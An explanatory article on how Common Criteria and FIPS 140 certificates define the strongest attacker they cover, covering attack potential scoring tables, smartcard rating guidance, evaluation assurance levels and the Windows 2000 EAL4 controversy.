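# How security certificates define the strongest attacker they cover, and what AI attackers change

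## What does a security certificate claim, and why does it name an attacker?

A security certificate for an IT product is an official statement that an independent laboratory examined the product and found that it met a written set of claims. Governments ask for these certificates when they buy passport chips, network equipment or encryption hardware. The international standard for the evaluations is Common Criteria (2022), which the standards bodies ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408. They also publish an evaluation method, the CEM (ISO/IEC 18045). The United States and Canada have a separate standard, FIPS 140, for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does a product's encryption. Its current version is *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

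Mariia Bakhtina, whose group at Masaryk University analyses certification data, says in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) that a Common Criteria certificate covers a defined product in a defined configuration, measured against claims that the vendor wrote. A FIPS 140 certificate covers the module inside its boundary and nothing around it. Neither certificate means that a product is secure in general, and NIST says that conformance to FIPS 140 "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure."

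At the higher grades of Common Criteria, a certificate claims only that the product resists attackers up to a stated strength. A certificate's attacker bound is the strongest attacker it claims the product can resist.

### Who takes part

The developer makes the product, writes down its security claims, and hands over evidence such as design documents and test results. A sponsor, sometimes a different company, requests the evaluation. The evaluator, who works at a laboratory, studies the evidence, tests the product, and writes an evaluation technical report with a pass or fail verdict and the reasons for it. The certification body, often a government agency, checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Common Criteria provides the evaluator's criteria but leaves the certification process to each scheme. The buyer then decides whether the certified product fits the intended use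 and whether to accept the remaining risk.

*CardOS V6.0 ID R1.2* (2026), a passport chip certificate from BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, lists most of these parties on a single page. Eviden Germany holds the certificate, BSI issued it, and the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik carried out the evaluation.

FIPS 140 divides the work in much the same way. A vendor takes its module to an accredited laboratory, and the laboratory sends a test report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Federal agencies buy from the program's list of validated modules.

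### What the documents contain: a passport chip

An electronic passport contains a contactless chip that stores the holder's details and portrait, and sometimes fingerprints or iris data. A border terminal reads this data by radio. Under the PACE protocol, the terminal must first prove that it knows a password visible on the document.

The target of evaluation (TOE) is the exact product, version and configuration that the evaluator examines, and it can be only part of what a buyer gets. BSI's *Machine Readable Travel Document using Standard Inspection Procedure with PACE* (2011) defines the TOE as the chip's circuitry, the software its manufacturer put on it, the operating system, the passport application and the guidance documents. It excludes the paper or plastic cover and the measures that fasten the chip to it, so a criminal could move a genuine chip into another booklet without altering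 anything the evaluator examined.

That BSI document is a protection profile, a reusable template of claims for a type of product. A security target is the equivalent for a single product. A developer can write one from scratch or claim conformance to a profile. BSI requires strict conformance to this profile, so a developer who claims it must include all its requirements and may add more.

Both kinds of document start with a security problem: what needs protection, who threatens it, and what the author assumes about the surroundings. They then set out the security functions the product must perform and how closely the evaluator must examine it. BSI describes each threat by its action, attacker and asset. In the threat called skimming, the attacker imitates a border terminal to get at the chip's data. This attacker has "high attack potential" but doesn't know the password and can't read it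 off the document. The asset is the confidentiality of the data. In the threat of physical tampering, the attacker also owns one or more genuine passports and can probe or modify the chip directly.

Some threats fall outside the claim no matter how weak the attacker is. The inspection procedure in this profile does not require the chip to prove its identity with a secret of its own, so, as BSI notes, the chip cannot stop someone from copying a genuine passport's data onto another chip. Even if a chip were certified to this profile at the highest grade, the certificate would not cover this kind of counterfeiting.

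### Why the claim needs an attacker

If BSI had left the attacker out and required only that nobody without the password can read the chip, a laboratory could not test the requirement. The password is short, and someone can open the chip with the techniques chip makers use to analyse failed parts. With unlimited money, time and samples, somebody would probably get some data out of it, so the requirement, read literally, is almost certainly false of every passport chip on the market. An evaluator who had found nothing after three months would also have no reason to stop rather than continue for three years. Two laboratories with different equipment could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

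Naming an attacker removes the difficulty, provided that there is some way to compare attacks. Common Criteria uses attack potential, which it defines as a "measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability". The effort depends on the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation, and on circumstances such as how long the opportunity lasts. Evaluators turn most of this into points. With such a scale in hand, the claim behind a certificate has a definite logical form:

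*For every attack a: if a takes place in environment E and needs effort of at most X, then product T still performs its stated security functions F.*

Here T is the target of evaluation (TOE), F comes from the security target, E is everything outside the TOE as described in the security target, and X is the attacker bound. In the passport profile, X is high attack potential, the highest level a Common Criteria certificate can cover. BSI pairs it with AVA_VAN.5, the top grade of vulnerability analysis.

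Each part of the formula limits what a buyer can conclude, starting with the environment. Evaluators treat the assumptions about it as true and never test them. One example in Common Criteria is the objective that administrators do not behave maliciously. The buyer can write penalties into the administrators' contracts, but evaluators will not check whether the administrators are honest. Before relying on a certificate, a buyer has to check that the security problem in the security target matches the buyer's own, that the real surroundings meet the stated objectives, and that staff follow the developer's guidance on installation and use. If any of these fails, the assurance no longer holds, even though the product has not changed.

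An evaluator can find a real weakness and still pass the product if exploiting the weakness would take more effort than the bound X. The standard's term for such a weakness is "residual vulnerability". If an attacker within the bound can use the weakness in the stated environment, it is an "exploitable vulnerability", which contradicts the claim.

Because the claim says "for every attack", one successful attack within the bound refutes it, but no number of failed attacks proves it. A laboratory can establish only something weaker, that competent people searched to a prescribed depth and did not find an attack that costs X or less. The standard allows for this by using the term "assurance", meaning grounds for confidence. A pass verdict means that the product has met the assurance requirements and that the specified level of confidence follows. How good those grounds are depends on how well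 the evaluator's search matches what real attackers would try.

The definitions don't require the attacker to be human. Common Criteria lists computer processes among its examples of threat agents, along with hackers and accidents. BSI defines the attacker as a person or a process acting on a person's behalf.

Two German certificates from 2026 cover different configurations of the same passport chip and claim resistance to attackers of different strength. BSI's *Xaica-α PLUS ePassport on MTCOS Pro 2.6 with SAC (PACE)* (2026) covers a configuration that uses PACE. Its assurance requirements are EAL4, one of seven standard packages of evidence and testing, plus extras that include AVA_VAN.5. BSI's *Xaica-α PLUS ePassport on MTCOS Pro 2.6 with SAC (BAC+PACE)* (2026) covers a configuration that also accepts Basic Access Control, an older protocol. The developer, operating system, expiry date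 and the rest of the assurance package are the same, but this certificate omits AVA_VAN.5, so it claims resistance only to the weaker attacker that comes with plain EAL4. The older protocol is the likely reason. BSI's PACE profile states that a product using Basic Access Control cannot avert skimming or eavesdropping as the profile defines them, and it quotes an International Civil Aviation Organization technical report that attributes the protocol's limits to its design. A ministry that asked only for a certified product could end up with either configuration.

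### Two ways of setting a bound

The formula suggests fixing X and then looking for an attack that requires less. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), a guide to the 2022 revision of Common Criteria, calls this the attack-based approach. The evaluator studies the product, its documentation and the research literature, forms hypotheses about possible flaws, and writes a test plan for that one product. The developer cannot know all the tests in advance. If researchers have published a new attack since the last evaluation of a similar chip, the evaluator has to consider it. The drawback is that the verdict depends on the evaluator's skill.

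The alternative is to list the safeguards a product must have and check for them. Within Common Criteria, ISO/IEC calls this the specification-based approach. A working group sets both the requirements and the tests in a protection profile, and the evaluator follows them without devising attacks specific to the product. Different laboratories should then reach the same verdict, and buyers can compare products requirement by requirement. ISO/IEC acknowledges that nobody tests for an important new attack if the working group did not think of it.

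A checklist supports a different claim, that product T has every safeguard on list L and that each one passed its test. A laboratory can finish checking that. To conclude that the product resists some attacker, the buyer must also assume that a product with everything on L would defeat attackers up to X. The people who wrote the list made that judgement when they wrote it, and no laboratory tests it on the individual product.

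Common Criteria supports both methods but relies mainly on the attack-based one at its higher grades, including for the passport chips above. The shared profiles that governments have developed under their mutual recognition arrangement use the specification-based method. FIPS 140 mainly uses a list of requirements in areas such as authentication, physical security, key management and self-tests, set at one of four security levels. NIST gives examples of attackers ("hackers, political activists, and economic competitors") but no measure of the effort any of them could make, and it says the designer's aim is to make any attack cost more than it could earn. Readers therefore have to infer the strongest attacker a FIPS 140 certificate covers from the safeguards it requires.

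### Where the schemes came from

The US Department of Defense published the first widely used criteria in 1983, known as the Orange Book for the colour of the cover. They sorted computer systems into classes from D up to A1, and each class paired a fixed set of security features with a fixed amount of evidence. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom followed in 1990 with the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which let developers state their own security functions and graded the evidence separately. ITSEC evaluators also rated a product's mechanisms basic, medium or high according to the expertise, opportunity and resources an attacker would need to defeat them, an early form of today's attack potential. North American and European governments merged their criteria into Common Criteria, which first appeared in 1996 and became an ISO standard, ISO/IEC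 15408, in 1999. The standard reached its fifth edition in May 2026, although Part 5, which holds the standard assurance packages and first appeared in 2022, is in its second. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists the main changes in the new Part 1 as changes to terminology, conformance claims and the rules for modular profiles, along with the correction of mistakes.

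FIPS 140 has a separate history. A working group from government and industry wrote FIPS 140-1, published in 1994. The group chose four levels so that one standard could cover both low-value administrative data and data on which lives depend, in locations ranging from guarded facilities to completely unprotected sites. FIPS 140-2 replaced it in 2001. NIST reviewed that version after five years, but the parties could not agree on a successor until ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard on the same subject, was revised in 2012. FIPS 140-3, which adopts that standard with some national changes, followed in March 2019.

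## How does Common Criteria score an attack?

When a Common Criteria laboratory finds an attack that works, it assigns points for the effort the attack takes and compares the total with the threshold for the grade the developer has claimed. Annex B of the 2022 edition of the evaluation method, the CEM, gives the scoring rules, including the factors, their values and a worked calculation.

Whoever writes a security target or protection profile uses the points before the evaluation to decide how strong an attacker the product should withstand. They score every attack that must not succeed, take the highest total and pick a grade that covers it. The evaluator then uses the points during testing. The evaluator can skip the calculation for a suspected weakness that is clearly within or beyond the assumed attacker's reach, but must do a full calculation for any weakness that proves exploitable.

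### The five factors

Elapsed time is the total time taken to find a weakness, develop an attack method and carry out the attack. Expertise means general skill with this kind of product and with ways of attacking it. A layman has none, a proficient person knows how such products behave, and an expert knows the underlying algorithms and hardware, as well as the techniques for devising new attacks. The level above that, multiple experts, is for attacks whose steps need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. A team of proficient people counts as proficient, whatever its size.

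The score for knowledge of the TOE depends on how closely the developer guards the information an attacker needs. Public information is on the internet. Restricted information is shared with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive information stays with particular teams inside the developer, and critical information is known to only a few individuals.

The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack consumes. Access is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and difficult beyond that. The window adds no points to the score if the attacker runs no risk of detection and can get as many copies as the attack needs. The window can also be too short for the attack to work. If a system changes its key every week and the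 attack takes two weeks, the evaluator treats the attack as impossible in that environment and gives it no score.

Equipment is standard if the attacker can easily buy or download it. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire. The CEM's examples include power analysis tools and hundreds of PCs linked over the internet. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, restricted or very expensive. The top level covers attacks that need different bespoke equipment at different steps.

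| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not possible |
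| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The definition of attack potential includes motivation, but the table has no row for it. Common Criteria explains that, except at the extremes, it is hard to derive a probability of attack from an attacker's motivation, and that the value of what the attacker wants depends on who is judging. Motivation matters earlier, when whoever writes the security target considers what expertise and resources an attacker would be willing to use.

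The factors can partly replace one another, since better tools or more skill can save time. The evaluator should use the less expensive combination. Evaluators can also choose a number between those for two levels. For example, the CEM suggests a number between 1 and 4 for an attack that uses up twenty copies of a product.

### From points to a verdict

The score of an attack *a* is a plain sum:

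*S(a) = time + expertise + knowledge + opportunity + equipment*

The total falls into one of five bands, and the band determines which grades of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the product can still meet.

| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential it requires | Grades the product can still meet | Grades it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |
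| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 and above | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | none |

Each grade therefore has a minimum score for successful attacks: 10 points for AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, 14 for AVA_VAN.3, 20 for AVA_VAN.4 and 25 for AVA_VAN.5. The evaluator lists the possible attack scenarios, scores each one on paper, and runs penetration tests where the analysis needs confirming. The product passes if every scenario that succeeded scores at least the grade's minimum.

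Each band is named for the attacker needed to carry out the attack. If an attack in the High band succeeds against a product, that product resists attackers only up to Moderate. To claim resistance to High attackers, a product must withstand every attack that scores below 25 points.

Suppose that an expert (6 points) takes a month (4) to extract a secret key from a product. The attack needs design information that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement (3), a few dozen copies of the product (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total of 21 is in the High band, so the product can still get a certificate at AVA_VAN.4 but not at AVA_VAN.5.

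Small changes in the estimates can change this verdict. If the design documents appear online, the 3 points for restricted knowledge disappear, the total drops to 18, and the product fails AVA_VAN.4 too. If the attack takes two months and everything else stays the same, the total is 24 and the product still fails AVA_VAN.5, but at three months the total is 27 and it passes.

A product can pass with a weakness still in it, called a residual vulnerability. The CEM specifies how serious such a weakness can be at each grade. At AVA_VAN.5, only an attacker rated Beyond High can exploit any remaining weakness. At AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, the developer can leave in a known weakness that takes 10 points to exploit, which is the score for one expert working for a month with public information, unlimited access and ordinary equipment. Common Criteria also warns that weaknesses that look hard to exploit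 individually can combine into an easier attack, because exploiting one may make another easier to exploit.

The ISO version of the CEM reached its fourth edition in May 2026. In the foreword, ISO/IEC lists the main changes as alignment with the new ISO/IEC 15408, updated terminology, and revised work units, the individual tasks that evaluators carry out. The list doesn't include the attack potential tables, which suggests that the values above still hold, although a small change is possible. Annex B is normative in the new edition, meaning that evaluators must follow it. ISO (2026) offers the standard for free, so anyone relying on a score can check the numbers there. The last 26 corrections to the 2022 CEM in the errata from Common Criteria (2025) don't change the tables.

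### Where the scale stops

The five factors have maximum values of 19, 8, 11, 10 and 9, so an attack can score up to 57 points. The strongest claim in Common Criteria covers attacks that score up to 24. Scores from 25 to 57 are Beyond High, and no grade covers them.

An attacker can score 25 without a government's resources. One expert who works for seven months with public information, unlimited access to the product and ordinary equipment gets 19 points for time and 6 for expertise. Under these tables, a product could have the highest grade of vulnerability analysis and still have a known flaw that this person could exploit.

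The scale also can't distinguish between very strong attackers, because each factor has a maximum score. Any duration over six months scores 19, whether it is seven months or seventy years. Experts from different fields score 8, whether there are two or two hundred of them. Several bespoke machines score 9, whatever they cost. A scheme could add a sixth grade with a threshold of, say, 40 points, but even the maximum total of 57 would not distinguish a large criminal group from an attacker with a thousand times its budget.

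Team size causes a different problem. The CEM treats the attacker as one or more people and counts the time the attacker takes. If that means calendar time, and if the seven months of work can be divided up, seven experts in the same field could finish in one month. They would score 6 + 4 = 10, while the lone expert scored 25 for the same amount of labour, because the table adds no points for the six extra experts. *Application of attack potential to hardware devices with security boxes* (2023) avoids most of this problem by counting hours of labour. This guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers products such as payment terminals and smart meters. It counts a week as 40 hours and unattended machine time at a third.

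### The CEM's own example

Annex B ends with a full calculation for a login system. Users enter a pass number of four to six digits at unguarded terminals spread over a wide area, with no limit on how long a person can sit at one. The system refuses numbers that repeat a digit or run in sequence. A terminal locks for an hour at the sixth wrong entry, but the count resets after five minutes. An attacker who makes five attempts every five minutes can therefore try 60 numbers an hour without locking the terminal.

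The worst case is a user who chooses only four digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers without a repeated digit. Excluding the seven rising and seven falling sequences leaves 5,026. On average the attacker finds the right number after trying half of them. At one attempt per minute, those 2,513 attempts take just under 42 hours.

Common Criteria concludes that a layman with easy access, standard equipment and no knowledge of the product can carry out this attack within days. It scores the attack at 1 point and calls the attack potential "not rated" because it falls below Basic. But in the tables, up to a week of elapsed time is worth 1 point and easy access is worth another, so the total should be 2. The Basic band also starts at 0, so no score can fall below it.

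Other totals are defensible too. The attacker needs 42 hours at a terminal, and easy access means less than a day, so access would be moderate and worth 4 points, for a total of 5. If nobody controls the terminals, though, access is arguably unlimited and worth 0, which would make the total of 1 correct after all. The verdict is the same either way, because all three totals fall in the Basic band and the product fails every grade. The words "not rated" may have been meant for the product, as the smartcard tables give "no rating" to a product that the lowest-scoring attacks can defeat. Still, a careful reader can get three different scores from this example, even though its facts are completely specified and undisputed.

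### How much the points can bear

Common Criteria describes the values in its tables as "not mathematically proven", and they may need adjusting for a particular technology or environment. Evaluators should ask the certification body for guidance. Annex B gives no measurements of real attacks to support the values. Adding up the points also assumes that fixed amounts of very different things are equivalent. Obtaining documents under a non-disclosure agreement adds 3 points, the same as going from one month of work to two, or from a layman to a proficient person. These equivalences may be reasonable as a committee's judgement, and they let laboratories compare their results. But a product whose worst attack scores 25 is not measurably safer than one at 24, even though only the first can have the top grade.

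The sum also doesn't include luck. If an attack depends on an unlikely event, the evaluator can argue for a different rating than the table gives, but has to justify it case by case.

A more basic limit is that evaluators can only score attacks that somebody has thought of. For AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, the search for attacks can be methodical, meaning the evaluator plans it beforehand and uses all the design evidence the developer has supplied. The evaluator might go through every interface looking for malformed input that could cause trouble, or look for a buffer overflow that would break the separation between parts of the system. A methodical search makes the evaluator less likely to overlook a whole area, but it can't turn up an attack that nobody in the laboratory is able to think of. An attack the laboratory misses doesn't affect the verdict, even if it would have scored 3.

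The standard's criteria deliberately exclude the mathematical quality of cryptographic algorithms. Evaluators do examine how a product uses an algorithm. For example, they work out how long it would take to guess a pass number, as above, and test whether a chip leaks its RSA key through its power consumption. They don't assess whether RSA itself could be broken. If somebody found a fast way to break it, the attack might score very few points against thousands of certified products, even though no evaluator had made a mistake. A certification body that wants assurance about the algorithms has to get it some other way, usually by approving a list of them.

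### The smartcard version

Passport chips, bank cards and similar devices have their own tables. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) contains the tables for EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria. The European Commission had not yet made this second version of the guidance legally binding when ENISA published it.

The main difference is that evaluators score an attack in two phases and add the results. Identification covers finding the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation covers repeating it on another chip, assuming that a different attacker follows step-by-step instructions from the first. Card issuers wanted the distinction because they need to know how hard an attack is to repeat once somebody has published the instructions.

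| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0; under a day 1; under a week 2; under a month 3; over a month 5; over four months 6 | 0; 3; 4; 6; 8; 10 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 2; expert 5; multiple experts 7 | 0; 2; 4; 6 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 4; critical 6; critical+ 9 | 0; 2; 3; 5; not practical |
| Copies needed | under 10: 0; under 30: 1; under 100: 2; over 100: 3 | 0; 2; 4; 6 |
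| Equipment | none 0; standard 1; specialised 3; bespoke 5; multiple bespoke 7 | 0; 2; 4; 6; 8 |
| Special test samples | public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 | not applicable |

Some of the definitions are more concrete than in the CEM. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is normally standard, and anything over €200,000 is bespoke. If the manufacturer plans to build *n* chips, finding an attack counts as impractical once it takes 2,000 copies or *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²) copies, whichever is lower. With 20,000 chips, the limit is 1,025 copies. The last row of the table covers chips with some protections switched off or with secrets the laboratory already knows. Developers lend these chips to laboratories to save time. Evaluators normally score the attack both with and without them and use the lower total.

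| The product resists attackers up to | Total for the cheapest successful attack |
|---|---|
| no rating | 0–15 |
| Basic | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 25–30 |
| High | 31 or more |

Unlike the CEM's bands, which describe what the attack requires, these labels describe what the product resists. So 31 points on the smartcard scale corresponds to 25 on the general one, and each is the threshold for AVA_VAN.5.

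The attack that scored 21 points earlier can be rescored here. Identifying it scores 15, because it takes an expert (5) just under a month (3) with restricted information (2), a few dozen copies (2) and specialised equipment (3). Suppose that a proficient person (2) can then follow the instructions to repeat the attack within a week (4), using one chip (0), specialised equipment (4) and no further inside information (0). This adds 10 points. The total of 25 means that the chip resists attackers up to Moderate, the same result as under the general tables.

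If the first attack yields a master key that all the chips share, ENISA allows no points for exploitation, because the instructions would already contain the key. The total stays at 15, and the chip gets no rating.

The smartcard tables are also stricter because they give fewer points for a slow attack. Under the general tables, the lone expert who needed seven months and ordinary equipment was already Beyond High. Under the smartcard tables, the same expert scores 12 for identification. Even if every repetition took another expert more than four months, exploitation would add only 16, and the chip would fail at AVA_VAN.5 with a total of 28.

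ENISA expects the testing of a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months, and says that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking one product. Evaluators therefore score longer attacks by extrapolation. For example, an evaluator who has recovered part of a key may estimate how long the rest would take, but needs measurements to support the estimate. The developer can challenge the score before certification. If the developer and the evaluator can't agree, the certification body decides.

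The same attack on an identical chip can also score lower in a later evaluation, once the technique is established. When an attack is new, the evaluator counts the time and skill that went into inventing it, but those points stop counting after a date that the certification body sets. ENISA's guidance includes a catalogue of known attack methods that laboratories have to consider, including fault injection, side-channel measurement and attacks on random number generators. The catalogue is a minimum, and the guidance encourages laboratories to look for other methods.

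Further versions are in preparation. The Common Criteria users' forum lists a project, ISO/IEC 25959, to apply attack potential to technology based on deep learning (CCUF, 2026).

### Software and attacks with several steps

Evaluators also use the smartcard tables for products that are nothing like smartcards, because there are few other accepted methods. GlobalPlatform, an industry association that certifies secure chips and trusted execution environments (protected areas inside the processors of phones and other devices), uses the tables for its certifications. O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, argues in a May presentation, *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, that the tables fit software badly.

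Part of the argument is that extracting a key from a connected device usually gains an attacker less than extracting one from a smartcard. Smartcards often hold a secret key that a whole class of devices shares, so losing it is a catastrophe, whereas a connected device usually has its own key, and extracting it breaks only that device. The main danger for connected devices is an attack that scales to many of them at once, which normally arrives over a network. Two of the factors matter little for such attacks. The number of copies matters mainly when an attack destroys chips, and the effort of removing a chip's packaging matters only to someone who has the chip in hand. Developers also patch connected devices regularly, which is often difficult or impossible with a card.

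The tables have no row for some other conditions that make a software attack hard, such as needing certain privileges on the device or having to wait for the victim to open a file. O'Donoghue leaves open whether such conditions belong in the rating. The presentation also separates general skill in software analysis from experience with one developer's architecture, and lists AI agents as a new topic under the time an attack takes.

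The objection about attacks with several steps comes with numbers. Successful remote attacks on trusted execution environments are rare, according to O'Donoghue, and almost all of them combine several vulnerabilities. In the case that O'Donoghue works through, the attacker needed four. Each one alone scores 6 to 8 points for identification, on the basis of one expert, one sample, standard equipment and a week to a month of work. (By ENISA's table those inputs give 8 or 9, a difference that doesn't affect the argument.)

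Evaluators can't add up the four scores, which would give 24 to 32. ENISA forbids this in its guidance on security boxes because it would count the same expert and tools several times, and the smartcard guidance likewise calls for one calculation for the whole attack path. If each flaw took about a month, that calculation gives 5 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment, a total of 11 for identification. If a proficient person can then repeat the attack in under a day with standard equipment, that adds 7. The total of 18 means that the product resists only Basic attackers. The general CEM tables would give 13 for four months and 6 for the expert, and that total of 19 is enough for AVA_VAN.3, one grade higher.

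Whether 18 is too low depends on what the score is for. The scale is supposed to measure the effort of finding an attack, so it is fair to complain that the score leaves out how unlikely it was that four usable flaws would exist and fit together. O'Donoghue notes that most vulnerabilities turn out not to be exploitable. For a buyer, though, a low score seems reasonable, because one expert with ordinary equipment broke the product in a few months, and a less skilled person could then repeat the attack in a day. GlobalPlatform's members include the developers whose products get these scores, and those developers would gain from a method that gave such attacks more points. The case against the tables is stronger where they lack a relevant factor, such as one for remote access, than where they simply produce a low number.

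GlobalPlatform's experts are working on a replacement to use for software, with a catalogue of attacks and a rating method. The presentation outlines three levels. At the lowest level, the attacker has limited time, little expertise on the target and publicly available tools, and finds obvious flaws. At the middle level, the attacker's time is still limited, but they know the target well and build or adapt tools. At the highest level, the attacker also has significant time and enough expertise to find flaws that require a deep understanding of the implementation. None of the levels has point values yet.

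## What does an evaluation assurance level say about the attacker?

Vendors usually advertise a product's evaluation assurance level (EAL), a number from 1 to 7, rather than its AVA_VAN grade. An EAL is a package of assurance requirements, not a score for how secure the product is. It specifies what evidence the developer must provide, how the developer must control its own work, and how thoroughly the evaluator must examine and test the product. Each package includes an AVA_VAN grade for vulnerability analysis, and only that grade defines the strongest attacker the evaluation covers.

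Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines the seven packages. ISO/IEC issued a new edition of Part 5 in 2026, so anyone relying on a row of this table should check it against the new edition.

| Level | Name | Main evidence added at this level | AVA_VAN grade | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | basic functional specification, user guidance | 1 | Basic |
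| EAL2 | Structurally tested | basic design, the developer's own test results, delivery procedures | 2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | architectural design, fuller test coverage, controls on the development site | 2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | modular design, source code or hardware drawings | 3 | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | semi-formal design, well-structured internals | 4 | Moderate |
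| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | formal model of selected security policies, simple layered design | 5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | formal specification and high-level design, confirmation of all the developer's tests | 5 | High |

A semi-formal description uses a notation with fixed rules and defined meanings, and a formal one uses mathematics. The description of EAL1 doesn't name an attack potential, but its vulnerability analysis component, AVA_VAN.1, has the same threshold as AVA_VAN.2.

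### More evidence, same attacker

The seven levels cover only four strengths of attacker. At EAL3, the developer has to test more of the product than at EAL2 and show that nobody is likely to tamper with it during development, but the attacker is still Basic. EAL6 and EAL7 share AVA_VAN.5, so a flaw that only a Beyond High attacker can exploit can remain in a product at either level.

The extra evidence does make the claim more believable. An evaluator who has a precise specification, all the source code and a simple design is more likely to find an easy attack if one exists. Formal proofs can go further. If a developer proves that no sequence of commands can break a security policy, the result holds however clever the sender is. But the proof covers only what is in the model, so a chip with a proven design could still leak its key through its power consumption. EAL7 requires formal work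 on selected policies, the specification and the high-level design, but no proof about the source code. Common Criteria has no higher AVA_VAN grade for a product with proofs. According to the standard, EAL7 is practical only for products with narrow security functions.

Common Criteria also describes the EALs as a balance between assurance and the cost and feasibility of getting it. EAL2 should require no more effort from the developer than good commercial practice. EAL4 is the highest level likely to be affordable for an existing product line, and a product at EAL5 was probably designed from the start to reach that level. A high EAL therefore gives a good deal of information about how the developer planned and documented the work.

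### What the plus in EAL4+ means

Developers can add requirements to an EAL, which Common Criteria calls augmentation. They can add a component from a family the EAL doesn't include, or replace a component with a higher one from the same family. They have to justify the addition, and they can't remove any of the EAL's requirements. Vendors usually write the result with just a plus sign, as in "EAL4+", which doesn't show what they added.

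For passport chips, such as the Xaica-α PLUS in its PACE configuration, the important addition to EAL4 is AVA_VAN.5. EAL4 alone contains AVA_VAN.3, which under the smartcard tables requires every successful attack to score at least 21 points. AVA_VAN.5 raises that minimum to 31 and the claimed attacker from Enhanced-Basic to High, the same level as at EAL7. The developer doesn't have to add much else, because AVA_VAN.5 relies on design documents and source code that EAL4 already requires.

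Other additions have nothing to do with the attacker. A common one is flaw remediation (ALC_FLR), which concerns how the developer handles flaws reported after the product is on sale. An operating system with flaw remediation and a chip with AVA_VAN.5 can both be "EAL4+", the label Microsoft uses in *Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 are Common Criteria Certified at EAL4+*. To find out which attacker a product resists, a buyer has to look up the AVA_VAN grade in the certificate or the security target.

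Sorting products by EAL can put them in the wrong order of claimed resistance to attackers. A plain EAL5 product has AVA_VAN.4, which covers Moderate attackers, while an EAL4 chip with AVA_VAN.5 is certified against stronger ones.

### Windows 2000 at EAL4

Microsoft announced an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002 and promoted it heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The evaluation used the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), a US government template. CAPP was written on the assumption that users were a non-hostile, well-managed community, and it required protection against accidental or casual attempts to bypass system security.

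The best-known critique was *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* by Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on operating system security at Johns Hopkins University. Shapiro objected first to the profile. *Data Protection and Security*, a METU OpenCourseWare page that retells the case, paraphrases the profile's conditions as "Don't hook this to the internet, don't run email", and don't install software unless you completely trust its developer. Few buyers of Windows 2000 can have met those conditions.

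In the formula from the first section, this objection concerns the environment E and the threats in the security target, not the EAL. The AVA_VAN grade sets only the attacker bound X. Adding the highest grade of vulnerability analysis would have changed little for a company whose staff used email, because Microsoft's claim would still have excluded attacks that rely on hostile users or untrusted programs, however few points they scored.

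CAPP described its environment as having a "moderate level of risk to the assets". In the mailing-list discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure* that November, Shapiro (2002) called the word "moderate" very unfortunate and blamed a kind of grade inflation. Shapiro wrote that people in the Common Criteria community worried that assurance would look impossibly difficult, so they tended to modestly exaggerate what the levels achieve.

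The critique's second objection was to EAL4 itself. The METU version says the rating shows that the developer did a lot of paperwork about its process, but shows nothing about the quality of the software, because evaluators inspect essentially none of the code. It's true that no EAL measures how many flaws the code contains, but that description is too strong for today's EAL4, which requires the evaluator to study part of the source code, run independent tests and look for attacks within reach of an Enhanced-Basic attacker. (The Windows 2000 evaluation predates the AVA_VAN grades, so the table above doesn't apply to it exactly.)

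Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people kept linking to Shapiro's critique as if it had discredited Common Criteria. Jarvis thought Shapiro was broadly right, and blamed readers who overstate what an EAL shows about security. Jarvis added that protection profiles are optional, take a lot of work to write, and hadn't caught on as their supporters had probably expected. A developer without a suitable profile had to define the security problem alone, which left even more room for convenient assumptions.

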